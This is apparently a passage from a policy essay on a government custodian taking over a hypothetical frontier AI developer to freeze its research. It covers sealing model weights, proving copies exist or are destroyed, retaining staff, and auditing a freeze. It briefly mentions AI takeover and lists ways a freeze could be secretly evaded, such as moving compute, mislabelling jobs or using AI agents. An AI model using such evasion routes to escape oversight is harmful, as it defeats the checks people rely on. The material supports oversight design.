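Cloud companies will probably cooperate if the law or their contracts require it, but the custodian would still have to trust their lists to some extent. It would have more trouble with staff, because two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a phone, and searching the homes of 3,000 employees would be unreasonable and, without warrants, illegal. The custodian could ask all employees to sign a statement that they have no copies, with serious penalties for lying, and investigate those whose logs look suspicious.

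The code is even harder to contain. Software engineers normally keep a full copy on their own computers, often including every past version, and the important parts may take up less space than a film. By the time a custodian arrived, hundreds of people might have had legitimate copies for years. The custodian could wipe the company's laptops but should assume that some of the code has got out. Code and research notes are much less dangerous without enough computing power, so it makes sense to focus mostly on the weights.

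### Seal the weights or delete them?

Keeping a model's few terabytes in ordinary cloud storage costs a few hundred dollars a year, so nearly all of the $3 million a month in the earlier example would go on guards, engineers and secure premises. Deleting the model would save that money, leave nothing to steal, and remove the temptation for a later government to restart the project.

Deletion is irreversible, and the custodian might be wrong about the danger. The model could also be evidence in the owners' lawsuit. If a judge ruled the takeover illegal, the government could return a sealed model but would have to pay for a deleted one. Researchers might also need the model to find out why it was dangerous, or to prepare for a similar one from another company.

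Deletion might not delay a restart by much, either. If the code, data and research records survived, a new owner could repeat Northmere's four-month run. At $0.7 billion a month for research computing, that would cost at most $2.8 billion, and probably less each year as training methods improved. To prevent a restart, the government would have to destroy the research records as well, and the researchers would still know what they had learned.

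Sealing seems better than deletion while the case is in court. The custodian should keep two encrypted copies of the unfinished model in different places, in case of a fire, and ask a judge for permission to delete the hundreds of others. That would remove most of the chances for theft without doing anything irreversible. After the lawsuits end, the argument for deleting the last copies is stronger if nobody can safely use the model and the vault looks insecure. The holding mandate would have to specify who can make that decision, because an order to keep the assets secure doesn't obviously permit destroying them.

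### Proving that a file still exists, or doesn't

A custodian should be able to show that it hasn't lost or swapped the sealed model. To check this, an outside inspector has to ask for something the custodian can't predict. If the custodian published the model's hash on the day of the takeover, repeating that hash five years later would prove nothing, because anyone could copy it from the announcement.

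One way to check that the custodian still has the whole 2-terabyte file is to divide it into 2 million blocks of 1 megabyte and record a fingerprint of each. Every month, the inspector picks 460 blocks at random, and the custodian has to produce them. If 1 percent of the file were missing, the inspector would have about a 99 percent chance of noticing, because the chance that all 460 blocks would be intact is 0.99 to the power of 460, or about 1 percent. More advanced versions let the custodian answer with a short mathematical proof, so the inspector never sees any of the model.

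These checks show only that the custodian has the file it registered. A custodian that had registered 2 terabytes of zeros would pass every time. Someone independent therefore has to run the model before it goes into the vault and confirm that it behaves like the one in Northmere's records. The checks also can't detect an extra copy elsewhere.

Proving destruction is harder, because no test can rule out an unencrypted copy on a drive that inspectors don't know about. For known devices, witnesses can watch a machine shred the drives, or an inspector can make a device fill its entire storage with new random data and then read it back, which leaves no room for the old file. If every copy was encrypted, destroying the decryption key makes them all unreadable, including backups that nobody can find.

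The custodian would have the best chance of showing that it had accounted for every copy of a model if records began before the takeover. A licensing law could require developers to encrypt their most capable models from the first day of training and register each copy as they make it. The custodian could then compare the register with what it finds and concentrate its search on copies that somebody had deliberately hidden.

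## Replacing managers and keeping the staff who are needed

To find every copy of the weights, the custodian would need help from people who know Northmere's systems. It could dismiss any of them on the first day, but they would also be free to leave, and competitors would be keen to hire the most knowledgeable.

### Taking over the managers' powers

A custodian can take away a manager's power without firing the manager. Under a law like FHFA's, Northmere's head of security could keep managing the guards but would lose the authority to approve transfers of the weights.

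A bankruptcy trustee also takes over the company's right to keep its legal advice confidential, and can waive it. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), a regulator suspected that officers and employees of a Chicago commodity broker had misused customers' money, but the firm's former lawyer refused to answer 23 of the regulator's questions. The trustee waived confidentiality, and a former director objected. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trustee because a trustee's appointment leaves the directors "completely ousted", and because dishonest managers could otherwise hide the evidence against them. With the same power, Northmere's custodian could read what the managers had told the company's lawyers about a failed safety test. Advice from a manager's personal lawyer would stay private.

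Bank regulators usually replace the people at the top because they helped cause the failure. The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires this for companies seized under Title II. The FDIC (2023) removed Silicon Valley Bank's senior management when it opened the bridge bank. Fortune (2023) reported that Mayopoulos still had to evaluate the remaining managers. FHFA also replaced the chief executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

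Even if Northmere's managers have done nothing wrong, the custodian would have good reason to remove the chief executive and the head of research, because both would want to restart the training run and the staff are used to following their orders. The head of data-centre operations might be more useful if kept on.

### Paying people to stay

On the night Silicon Valley Bank failed, the FDIC emailed the bank's employees an offer of 45 days' work at one and a half times their salary. The bank had 8,528 staff at the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *SVB's New Owner, the FDIC, Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment* (2023) reported that the email also warned employees they would lose their jobs after the 45 days. In the same article, a spokesperson said that asking staff to stay is standard practice and one of the first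 things the FDIC does as receiver.

Northmere's custodian could make everyone a similar offer while it worked out whom it needed. But the formula is less generous than it looks at a company that pays largely in shares. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year in salary and $800,000 in shares. If a freeze makes the shares worthless, one and a half times her salary is $600,000, half of what she earned before. Silicon Valley Bank's staff lost millions in a similar way when its stock collapsed, as Pringle (2023) reported.

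After the first 45 days, the staff needed for a freeze would want longer contracts. The custodian could offer them contracts a year at a time, with part of the pay due only after they had trained a successor.

Bankruptcy law is much stricter about this kind of payment. The U.S. Bankruptcy Code's *Section 503(c)* (2007) allows an executive a retention bonus only if the executive has a genuine job offer elsewhere at the same pay or better, and the business couldn't survive without that person's work. The bonus can't exceed ten times the average bonus paid to non-management staff that year or, if they received none, 25 percent of any similar payment to the executive the year before.

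Companies mostly avoid these rules by paying early. About 7,300 companies filed for chapter 11 in the 2020 fiscal year, and none asked a court to approve a retention bonus for executives, according to GAO's *Enhanced Authority Could Strengthen Oversight of Executive Bonuses* (2021). But 42 of them had paid about $165 million in such bonuses before filing, some of it just two days before. Northmere's directors could do the same if they heard that a custodian was coming.

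The restrictions can also apply to the technical managers a custodian most needs. In *In re Fieldstone Mortgage Co* (2010), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maryland refused retention pay for a group of department heads who counted as officers, including one who ran the company's computing systems and firewalls. When the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware considered bonuses for two vice presidents, it started from the plain meaning of the title, which makes a vice president an officer. The vice president at Northmere who knows where all the backups are could face the same obstacle. It would also be hard to argue that someone is essential to a business's survival when their job is to help shut most of it down.

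For ordinary employees, a judge only has to find that the circumstances justify a bonus. An AI custodian would do better to follow this rule for everyone except the most senior managers.

### Would a takeover destroy what it seized?

The blogger jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that coercion would ruin an AI developer. According to jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading developer, nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge that people learned by doing the work and never wrote down, such as how to tell which odd experimental results matter. Only a few researchers have this knowledge, and many of them are already so rich that money alone won't keep them.

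The blogger imagines the government forcing a developer to retrain its model for military use. The staff keep working, but they stop staying late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four senior people leave within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors become nervous, so the government guarantees the company's debts and demands more oversight in return. By the end, the government controls a developer that has fallen behind its competitors.

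The scenario is invented, and the blogger expects many of its details to be wrong. The best real example in the essay is Meta, which had hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but hadn't yet rejoined the leading US developers. That suggests a good team is hard to buy, although Meta may have had other problems.

If this argument is right, a government that wants Northmere's next model should be very worried. In a freeze, the government has less reason to worry because it wants the research team to be slow or gone. Losing investors would still hurt, but the custodian would have to deal with that anyway.

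The custodian would still need some of the tacit knowledge. Suppose an old server appears on none of Northmere's diagrams, and only one engineer knows that it holds the filter that stops the public model from giving advice on nerve agents. If that engineer has left, the custodian might switch the server off to save money and make the public model more dangerous.

Reluctant employees would also be a problem. If an engineer says it will take three weeks to list every copy of the weights, the custodian can't easily tell whether the job is difficult or the engineer is stalling. It could ask two people separately and compare their answers with the storage bills. Some safety researchers might be glad to help with a freeze, even though in the essay's scenario they are the first to quit when the government orders them to remove a model's restrictions.

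### Whom the custodian needs

A freeze that keeps the public model running would need perhaps a third of Northmere's 3,000 staff. The division below is a rough guess.

| Team | Now | Under a freeze | Main work under a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 900 | 40 | Explain past experiments and help find copies |
| Training systems and data centres | 400 | 100 | Shut machines down safely; maintain those the public model uses |
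| Product and serving | 500 | 210 | Keep the public model working |
| Security | 120 | 180 | Guard the weights and watch the logs |
| Safety testing and misuse monitoring | 180 | 120 | Catch dangerous uses of the public model |
| Sales and customer support | 500 | 200 | Look after existing customers |
| Legal, finance and personnel | 250 | 150 | Handle lawsuits, contracts and pay |
| Data collection for new models | 150 | 0 | None |
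| Total | 3,000 | 1,000 | |

Only the security team grows. The 40 researchers matter most in the first few months, and the custodian could let most of them go once they have explained the records. If the custodian switched off the public model and locked the weights in a vault, it would eventually need only a small team of guards, engineers and lawyers.

Keeping the staff who are needed would be affordable. If researchers cost an average of $80,000 a month in cash and everyone else costs $30,000, Northmere's payroll is $135 million a month. Paying the 1,000 people in the table one and a half times their normal pay would cost about $48 million a month.

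### The researchers who leave

Dismissing the other 860 researchers would save money but help Northmere's competitors. Someone who has spent a year learning why large training runs fail can explain it to a new employer in an afternoon. Many AI developers are based in California, which doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, so researchers can move between developers at will, as jhallard points out.

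Employees who leave still can't take secret documents or use trade secrets, but a lawsuit over this can be slow and hard to win. HSBC hired 42 of Silicon Valley Bank's employees around the time that bank collapsed. First Citizens, which bought the failed bank, sued for $1.2 billion and alleged a plan called "Project Colony" to obtain confidential information about technology and healthcare clients (Banking Dive). Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed most of the allegations in July 2024 (Bloomberg, *HSBC to Face Trimmed Down Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over SVB Hires*, 2024). She wrote that the case against most defendants showed only "a failed bank and employees decamping to a better business opportunity", but she let three claims over trade secrets and breach of contract continue (Banking Dive). In May 2026 a judge again dismissed most of the case (Weld, *HSBC Defeats Most Claims In First Citizens' Poaching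 Suit*, 2026).

Northmere's custodian would have an even weaker position against a researcher who left with only their experience. If a few dozen researchers helped three competitors finish their next models a month sooner, freezing one company would speed up development elsewhere. This is a strong argument for limiting research at all the leading developers at once.

The custodian could also pay researchers not to leave. Keeping all 860 on their normal cash pay would cost about $69 million a month, and total monthly payroll would be $117 million, still less than before the takeover. Their contracts could forbid them from working for a competitor while they remained employees. But Congress might not like paying people nearly $1 million a year each to do nothing, and the offer wouldn't appeal much to wealthy researchers who mainly want interesting problems. The custodian would do better to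 concentrate on the hundred or so who know the most about the unfinished model.

The custodian would need to be careful not to dismiss foreign researchers hastily, because some might leave the country and join a foreign developer. AI developers employ many people on work visas, as jhallard notes. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or arrange a different status.

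Congress could instead ban key researchers from joining other developers for a year or two, overriding California's rule against noncompete agreements. That would punish people who had done nothing wrong, and they would probably sue. Even if the ban survived in court, it would be hard to enforce abroad.

### What happens when AI does the research

jhallard raises a good counterargument in the same essay. Developers are trying to automate as much of their research as possible, which could make individual employees less important. jhallard expects support and finance jobs to shrink first, then software engineering, though nobody knows how much of the best researchers' work can be automated. A government would find it easier to control a company run by 15 executives and many AI systems than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, so it might get control simply by waiting.

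This would help a freeze in some ways. The custodian would need fewer people, and more of Northmere's methods would be in files and agents' instructions, which the custodian could seal, instead of in the heads of people who can leave. The custodian could also ask AI agents to map the company's systems, although it shouldn't rely on agents that run on the model it was trying to contain.

But automation would also make it much easier to restart development. If Northmere depends on several hundred researchers and they scatter, a later government that wants to resume the work has to hire them back. If agents can do most of the research, that government needs only the files and enough chips. The loss of staff would no longer protect a freeze, so the freeze would depend more on the custodian's legal instructions.

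### Where the custodian would find its own experts

A custodian that relied entirely on Northmere's employees couldn't tell when they were wrong or lying, so it would need some experts of its own. The FDIC's experience suggests it should find them well before the takeover.

In early 2008 the FDIC's division for failed banks was authorised to employ 227 people. By September it was authorised to employ 825 but had only 259 at work. It reviewed more than 25,000 applications, and by 2011 it had more than 2,100 employees, over 80 percent of them temporary. The FDIC had learned from the 1980s and early 1990s not to hire permanent staff for temporary work, because cutting their jobs afterwards had been slow, disruptive and bad for morale.

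The FDIC's plan to borrow trained employees from other divisions didn't work as intended, since the bank supervisors it was counting on were busy with the same crisis. Over 60 retirees were much more useful because they could start immediately. Contractors, who accounted for 60 percent of receivership expenses in 2008, also helped, but the FDIC had trouble approving and supervising so many contracts.

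An AI custodian could use temporary staff for the takeover and the search for copies. But the people guarding the weights might be there for a decade, so at least their leaders should have permanent jobs. The custodian would also find it harder to hire than the FDIC did, because the FDIC opened temporary offices in places where many finance professionals were looking for work. Good AI engineers might have several offers, unless the whole industry had crashed.

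The nearest equivalent to the FDIC's retirees would be engineers who have left AI developers for universities, government laboratories or early retirement. Their knowledge would go out of date quickly, perhaps within a year or two for the newest training methods. They could still check whether chips were idle and find large files, and those tasks would make up much of the first week's work.

Engineers on loan from Northmere's competitors would have the most current knowledge, but also a serious conflict of interest. They might learn which of Northmere's experiments had failed, which could save their employer months of work even if they copied no files. They might also have a financial reason to give bad advice. An engineer with $5 million of shares in a competitor would gain $100,000 from recommending that Northmere's public model be switched off, if doing so raised the value of those shares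 by 2 percent.

Federal ethics law generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the ban doesn't normally cover contractors' staff. The custodian should therefore hire its senior experts as temporary government employees and make them sell any shares in AI companies. If the custodian had to borrow someone from a competitor in an emergency, that person could answer narrow technical questions, such as how to stop a type of chip safely, without seeing Northmere's code or research records.

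## Stopping development while holding the firm

A custodian could stop Northmere's research without becoming an AI developer. Switching off the training run takes a few hours, and keeping it off mostly requires guards, auditors and strict instructions. But if the public model stays online, the custodian would also have to run a business with $1 billion of revenue a month, which would give it reasons to resume development.

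### What to stop and what to keep

| Stop | Continue | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs of any size | Guarding the weights and the data centres | Serving customers |
| Experiments on training methods and data | Maintaining machines and software still in use | Safety research |
| Using AI models to do AI research | Paying staff, filing accounts, keeping evidence for lawsuits | Fixing faults in the public model |

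The activities to stop are close to what Larsen and Dean (2026) call capabilities work in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing the whole industry. They also count producing and filtering training data as capabilities work.

"Training" has to cover more than pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, to improve it at tasks such as coding. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example of how much this later stage can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well in pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

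Small experiments matter because they produce better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements. If Northmere's researchers kept finding improvements during a two-year freeze, a later government could use all those improvements in its first training run, or a thief could sell them.

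It isn't enough to cut most of the research computing, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If the custodian kept all the researchers but left them a tenth of their computing, progress would fall to roughly 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of its old rate. This rough formula may not hold for such a deep cut, but the estimate is a good reason to aim for zero computing.

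The custodian also has to stop staff from giving research tasks to AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven work used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July. Locking down Northmere's own models wouldn't be enough, because an engineer could buy access to a competitor's models.

Listing the programs that may run would be safer than listing those that may not. The software that assigns jobs to chips could then refuse any program not on the list. Otherwise, someone could train a model on the chips that serve the public, many of which may be idle at night.

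### The three disputed activities

**Serving customers.** The best argument for keeping the public model online is that hospitals and businesses depend on it and did nothing wrong. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, add that outside access spreads power and lets the public see what models can do. But customers can use the model for their own AI research, so some of the work the custodian banned at Northmere could continue elsewhere. Competitors can also train their models on its answers, a practice called distillation.

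I would keep serving the existing model in most cases, but refuse AI developers as customers and never train on users' conversations. A determined competitor could still buy access through another company. That should matter less over time, because competitors that have built better models can learn less from an ageing one.

**Safety research.** Someone may eventually have to show that the unfinished model is safe or find a way to control it, and researchers can't do either without studying it. The cost would be modest. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in the week EconoTimes describes, and the same share at Northmere would cost $42 million a month.

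A method for controlling a model often also makes it more useful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers came partly out of safety research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Northmere's researchers would also have an incentive to describe their old projects as safety work. Westover and Sheffield would rather ban some harmless work than allow work that speeds up AI. They allow narrow safety research, but suggest dropping that exception if it makes their definition too hard to apply.

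A custodian could let scientists test the existing models and study how they work inside, but not train them. The ban on training would rule out some valuable research, such as checking whether a new training method makes a model more honest. Outside scientists should choose the projects, since Northmere's own researchers may want their old jobs back.

The holding mandate could allow the custodian to make repairs that an outside reviewer approves, since leaving a dangerous flaw in the model would be irresponsible. But a repair might involve more reinforcement learning, which can also make the model more capable. The custodian should therefore first try a filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or answers. If only retraining will work, outside testers could run the same capability tests on the old and new versions, and the custodian would have to discard the new version if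 it scored clearly higher.

### Getting out of the computing leases

Stopping the training run saves very little money by itself, because Northmere has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them. To get out of that obligation, the custodian would need something like the power of repudiation, which the FDIC lists among its special powers as a receiver.

Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the FDIC can repudiate a failed bank's contract or lease if it considers the contract burdensome and thinks ending it would help put the bank's affairs in order. It must decide within a reasonable time. The other party can claim its "actual direct compensatory damages", but not lost profits or punitive damages. A landlord or equipment owner can claim the rent due up to the repudiation, but usually nothing for the remaining years of the lease.

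Suppose a failed bank has ten years left on the lease of an office it no longer needs, at $100,000 a month. If the FDIC notifies the landlord at the end of March that it is ending the lease, the landlord can claim rent owed up to then, but not the $12 million for the remaining ten years. The landlord may recover little even on a valid claim if the bank can't pay all its creditors.

If Congress gave an AI custodian the same power, lawyers would argue about whether Northmere was leasing equipment or buying a computing service. A supplier of services could claim direct damages, and it and the custodian would dispute how much of the supplier's lost income counted as lost profits. Northmere is solvent, so its suppliers could expect payment in full. If they got almost nothing, they might sue the government for taking their contract rights.

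A fairer law might let suppliers claim what they actually lost. Suppose Northmere's research leases have 24 months left at $0.7 billion a month:

- **Strong market.** The owners find new tenants after two months at 90 percent of the old rent. They lose about $2.9 billion.
- **Weak market.** They wait six months and then get half the old rent, so they lose $10.5 billion.

The custodian also needs to know what each contract covers. A receiver generally has to accept or reject a contract as a whole, so if one lease covers both research and the public model, rejecting it could take the public model offline. A licensing law could require developers to keep research and public service in separate contracts. Before the owner takes back any machine, the custodian has to make sure no weights remain on it.

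### What each kind of freeze costs

Using the monthly figures from the start, in billions of dollars:

| Choice | Revenue | Research computing | Serving | Staff and other items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stopped, all leases kept, public model on | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Research leases repudiated, public model on | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Everything off, all leases repudiated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
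| Everything off, all leases kept | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.5 |

These figures leave out suppliers' claims. Even the $2.9 billion claim from the strong market would take nearly 15 months to pay from the $0.2 billion monthly surplus. The figures also assume that staff costs stay the same. Cutting the staff to 1,000 and paying those who remain one and a half times their old salaries would improve each result by almost $0.1 billion.

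Real developers have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic has committed to multi-billion-dollar cloud contracts, while its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times what Northmere spends on computing.

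The custodian has a strong financial reason to keep selling access. Once it has dropped the research leases, switching off the public model turns a monthly surplus of $0.2 billion into a monthly deficit of $0.3 billion, a difference of $6 billion a year. If it has to keep all the leases, the difference is $12 billion a year. If an evaluator reported that criminals were using the public model to break into banks, the custodian would have to give up nearly all its income to switch the model off.

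The pressure to update the model would grow as it aged and customers left. After a few "maintenance" updates to keep up with competitors, the custodian would be developing AI again.

Congress could reduce the temptation by sending Northmere's revenue to the Treasury and giving the custodian a budget that stays the same whether the model is on or off. The Treasury would still want the money, so another official should have the power to switch the model off for safety reasons.

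### How much would freezing one firm slow AI?

Freezing development at one firm probably would not delay the most advanced AI by much. Suppose the state freezes development at Northmere when it is three months ahead of its closest competitor. If the competitor continues at its old pace, it will reach the level where Northmere stopped in three months, so the freeze delays the most advanced AI by about three months. If Northmere is in third place, the delay might be close to zero.

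Freed chips could shorten the delay. Suppose the competitor spends $2 billion a month on research computing and takes over Northmere's $0.7 billion worth of chips. Its research would speed up by about 14 percent under Greenblatt's formula. If it also hired enough of Northmere's researchers to increase its research labour by 10 percent, the total speedup would be about 21 percent. Assuming both companies had been moving at the same pace, it would catch up in two and a half months, and after about 15 months it would be more advanced than Northmere would have been without the freeze.

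A custodian could keep the leases and leave the chips idle, but this would cost $8.4 billion a year. It could also sublet the chips to companies that promised not to train AI models, such as weather forecasters, if someone checked that they kept the promise. If it gave up the leases, the suppliers would lose least in a strong market, when they could easily rent the chips to another developer. The cheapest way to stop development could therefore also be the one that helps competitors most.

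Algorithms matter as well as chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform that many operations in three months if each averaged 400 trillion a second. A company that obtained Northmere's methods could therefore use them without a giant data centre.

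*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on a web forum, called this really bad news for plans that rely on monitoring large amounts of computing. Another user replied that Anthropic's biggest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. Finding new methods can also take far more computing than the final run, so the figure doesn't mean any company with 32,000 chips could become a leading developer.

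Competitors are also moving quickly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, looked at how well OpenAI's models predict text from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this measure had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Radar Digital notes that measures of what the models can do haven't sped up as much, so the true pace is uncertain.

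A custodian also cannot recall copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

A freeze could slow some followers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have weaker US models to distil from and less to steal. That argument is about slowing the whole US industry. If the government froze only Northmere, followers could copy the next-best American developer.

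The government also risks freezing the wrong company. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. If Northmere was the most careful developer, a freeze could leave less careful companies in the lead. But this objection is much weaker if Northmere has lost control of its unfinished model or can't stop thieves from copying it. Custody could then prevent a specific disaster, even if it didn't change the overall pace of AI.

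### What a wider halt would need

Freezing or slowing every leading developer would do more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15 percent of companies' computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to prepare stronger measures.

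In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need for a halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours a halt. They rate a measure's readiness as "high" if no technical obstacle remains, "medium" if it needs a lot of work, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype or a clear definition.

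| Measure | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspect data centres regularly | High |
| Restrict what a data centre can do, for example with a switch that disables its chips | High |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Define and ban dangerous research on algorithms | Medium |
| Build chips that report their own location | Low |
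| Use features built into chips to control what they run | Low |

The ratings cover only technology. Barnett and colleagues also rate tracking key researchers as high, but many people would object to it much more than to counting chips. Limits on chips also gradually become less effective if researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with fewer of them.

An alternative is to stop making new AI chips. The factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rival countries could check fairly easily that they had closed. Existing chips would keep working, so stopping production would help more the sooner it happened.

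*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Custody would be a small part of such a system, used mainly for companies that defied a halt order or couldn't secure their models.

### How an outsider could tell that the freeze is real

The absence of a new model would prove very little about whether development had stopped, since developers often train a model for months before releasing it. A custodian could announce a freeze and secretly finish a training run, perhaps because the military wanted the result.

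Lifland says auditors have to confirm that the computing they can see is doing what the company reports, and look for computing they can't see. Larsen and Dean suggest recording every computing job, who started it and what data it used, and having outside auditors check the company's summary. In a longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat.

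That may be enough to slow a company down, but it isn't enough for a freeze. Six percent of Northmere's total computing is about a tenth of what it previously used for research. By Greenblatt's formula, that could support about a third of its previous pace of progress if the research team were still there.

It's much easier to check that a chip is off than to work out what it's doing. If a research site drew 200 megawatts during training, running a tenth of its chips would take roughly 20 megawatts, which would show clearly on the electricity meter. Detailed audits could then focus on the chips that serve the public.

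| Sign of a real freeze | How to check it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research sites use almost no electricity | Get readings from the power company | The work has moved to another site |
| Northmere no longer pays for research chips | Compare its accounts with suppliers' bills | A partner pays instead |
| The public model isn't improving | Give it the same secret tests every month | A better model exists but stays private |
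| Serving chips only answer customers | Inspect a random sample of jobs without warning | Staff have mislabelled the jobs |
| The research team has left or changed jobs | Check payroll and interview staff | Contractors or AI agents do the work |

A sudden failure on one of these tests wouldn't always mean cheating. The public model's score might rise because engineers had fixed a fault in the software around it. But if the score and the electricity bill rose in the same month, inspectors should visit the day they notice.

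The inspectors shouldn't depend on the custodian for access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company and give them access similar to what its own risk assessors have. A frozen firm could do something similar, with some inspectors reporting to Congress. Employees should also be able to contact the inspectors privately, because an engineer who gets an odd request to reserve 5,000 chips over a holiday weekend may know about a restart before any meter detects it.

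## Preventing political use of a seized firm: Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A government that wanted the results of Northmere's research could also openly order the firm to restart it. The conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is the longest American example of how officials treat a seized company. FHFA took them over in September 2008 to stabilise them and still controls them. In January 2026, President Trump ordered them to buy $200 billion of mortgage bonds.

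### From rescue to profit

Both boards consented on a Saturday, and FHFA's director announced the takeover on Sunday. In *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart at News Conference*, Lockhart (2008) promised that the companies would open as normal on Monday under new chief executives, Herb Allison at Fannie Mae and David Moffett at Freddie Mac. FHFA planned to run the companies only "until they are stabilized". It stopped their dividends and banned them from lobbying, but the plan did nothing to prevent politicians from asking the companies for favours.

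Treasury agreed to keep both companies solvent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2020), Treasury first promised up to $100 billion to each, with no end date. In return it got senior preferred stock, which is paid before all other shares, and the right to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock for almost nothing. The companies owed a 10 percent annual dividend on the money they drew, and when they couldn't afford it, they borrowed from Treasury to pay it.

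In August 2012 Treasury and FHFA replaced that dividend with the "profit sweep", under which the companies handed over everything they earned above a small reserve. The Dallas Fed's *After the bust, the long road to housing finance reform* explains that this ended the circular borrowing and suited the Obama administration, which wanted to wind the companies down. The housing market then recovered, and in 2013 the companies reported profits of nearly $84 billion and $49 billion, largely because of one-off gains. The old dividend would have cost them about $19 billion that year, but the sweep entitled Treasury to nearly all of the profit. Shareholders sued and years later won damages, but they couldn't undo the deal.

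| Treasury's account with the two companies | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Drawn by Fannie Mae | 119.8 |
| Drawn by Freddie Mac | 71.7 |
| Dividends paid to Treasury by mid-2020 | 301 |
| Treasury's remaining claim at the end of 2024 | 341 |

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have paid Treasury far more in dividends than they drew from it, but the dividends didn't count as repayment, so they still owe more than they drew. Since 2019 they have been able to keep their profits, but doing so increases Treasury's claim, which rose by another $26.8 billion in the 2025 fiscal year (U.S. Treasury, 2026).

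The 2019 change also reversed the purpose of the conservatorships. The Obama administration had been preparing to close the companies, but the first Trump administration wanted to rebuild their capital and release them, even though Congress had not passed a new law in between. For an AI firm, the equivalent would be a custodian who stopped development under one president and resumed it under the next.

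### Other uses for the companies

Some early uses of the companies were close to their normal work. In 2009 the Obama administration had Fannie Mae run a national programme that paid lenders to reduce struggling borrowers' monthly payments. Both companies also refinanced loans for people who owed more than their homes were worth.

Congress used the companies to raise money for purposes that had less to do with housing. In December 2011 it made them raise the fees they charge for guaranteeing mortgages by 0.1 percentage points and send the extra money to Treasury, to help pay for two more months of a payroll tax cut. That is about $300 a year on a $300,000 mortgage. Congress later extended the increase to 2032 to help fund an infrastructure law.

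FHFA's priorities have also changed with each administration. In 2023, under President Biden, the agency changed the companies' fees in a way that conservatives thought punished borrowers with good credit. Under President Trump, it has cut the companies' affordable-housing and fair-lending requirements for 2026 to 2028, Legis1 reported.

The bond order, which Trump announced on January 8, was a much bigger step. Buying more mortgage bonds should raise their prices and let lenders offer slightly cheaper mortgages. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's $200 Billion MBS Order Asserts New Power Over Markets* (2026) pointed out that steering markets like this is traditionally the Federal Reserve's job. *From $40 billion to $225 billion* (Slodysko, 2026) reports that FHFA emailed the companies four days after the announcement, raising each one's limit on mortgage bond holdings from $40 billion to $225 billion.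 They could start buying before FHFA had approved their plans.

That email reversed nearly two decades of agreement between the parties that the companies' portfolios should stay small. Together the new limits allowed about $170 billion more than Trump had asked for, although FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said the companies wouldn't buy more than $200 billion. Edward Pinto, a former Fannie Mae executive now at a conservative think tank, compared the order to a "sugar high".

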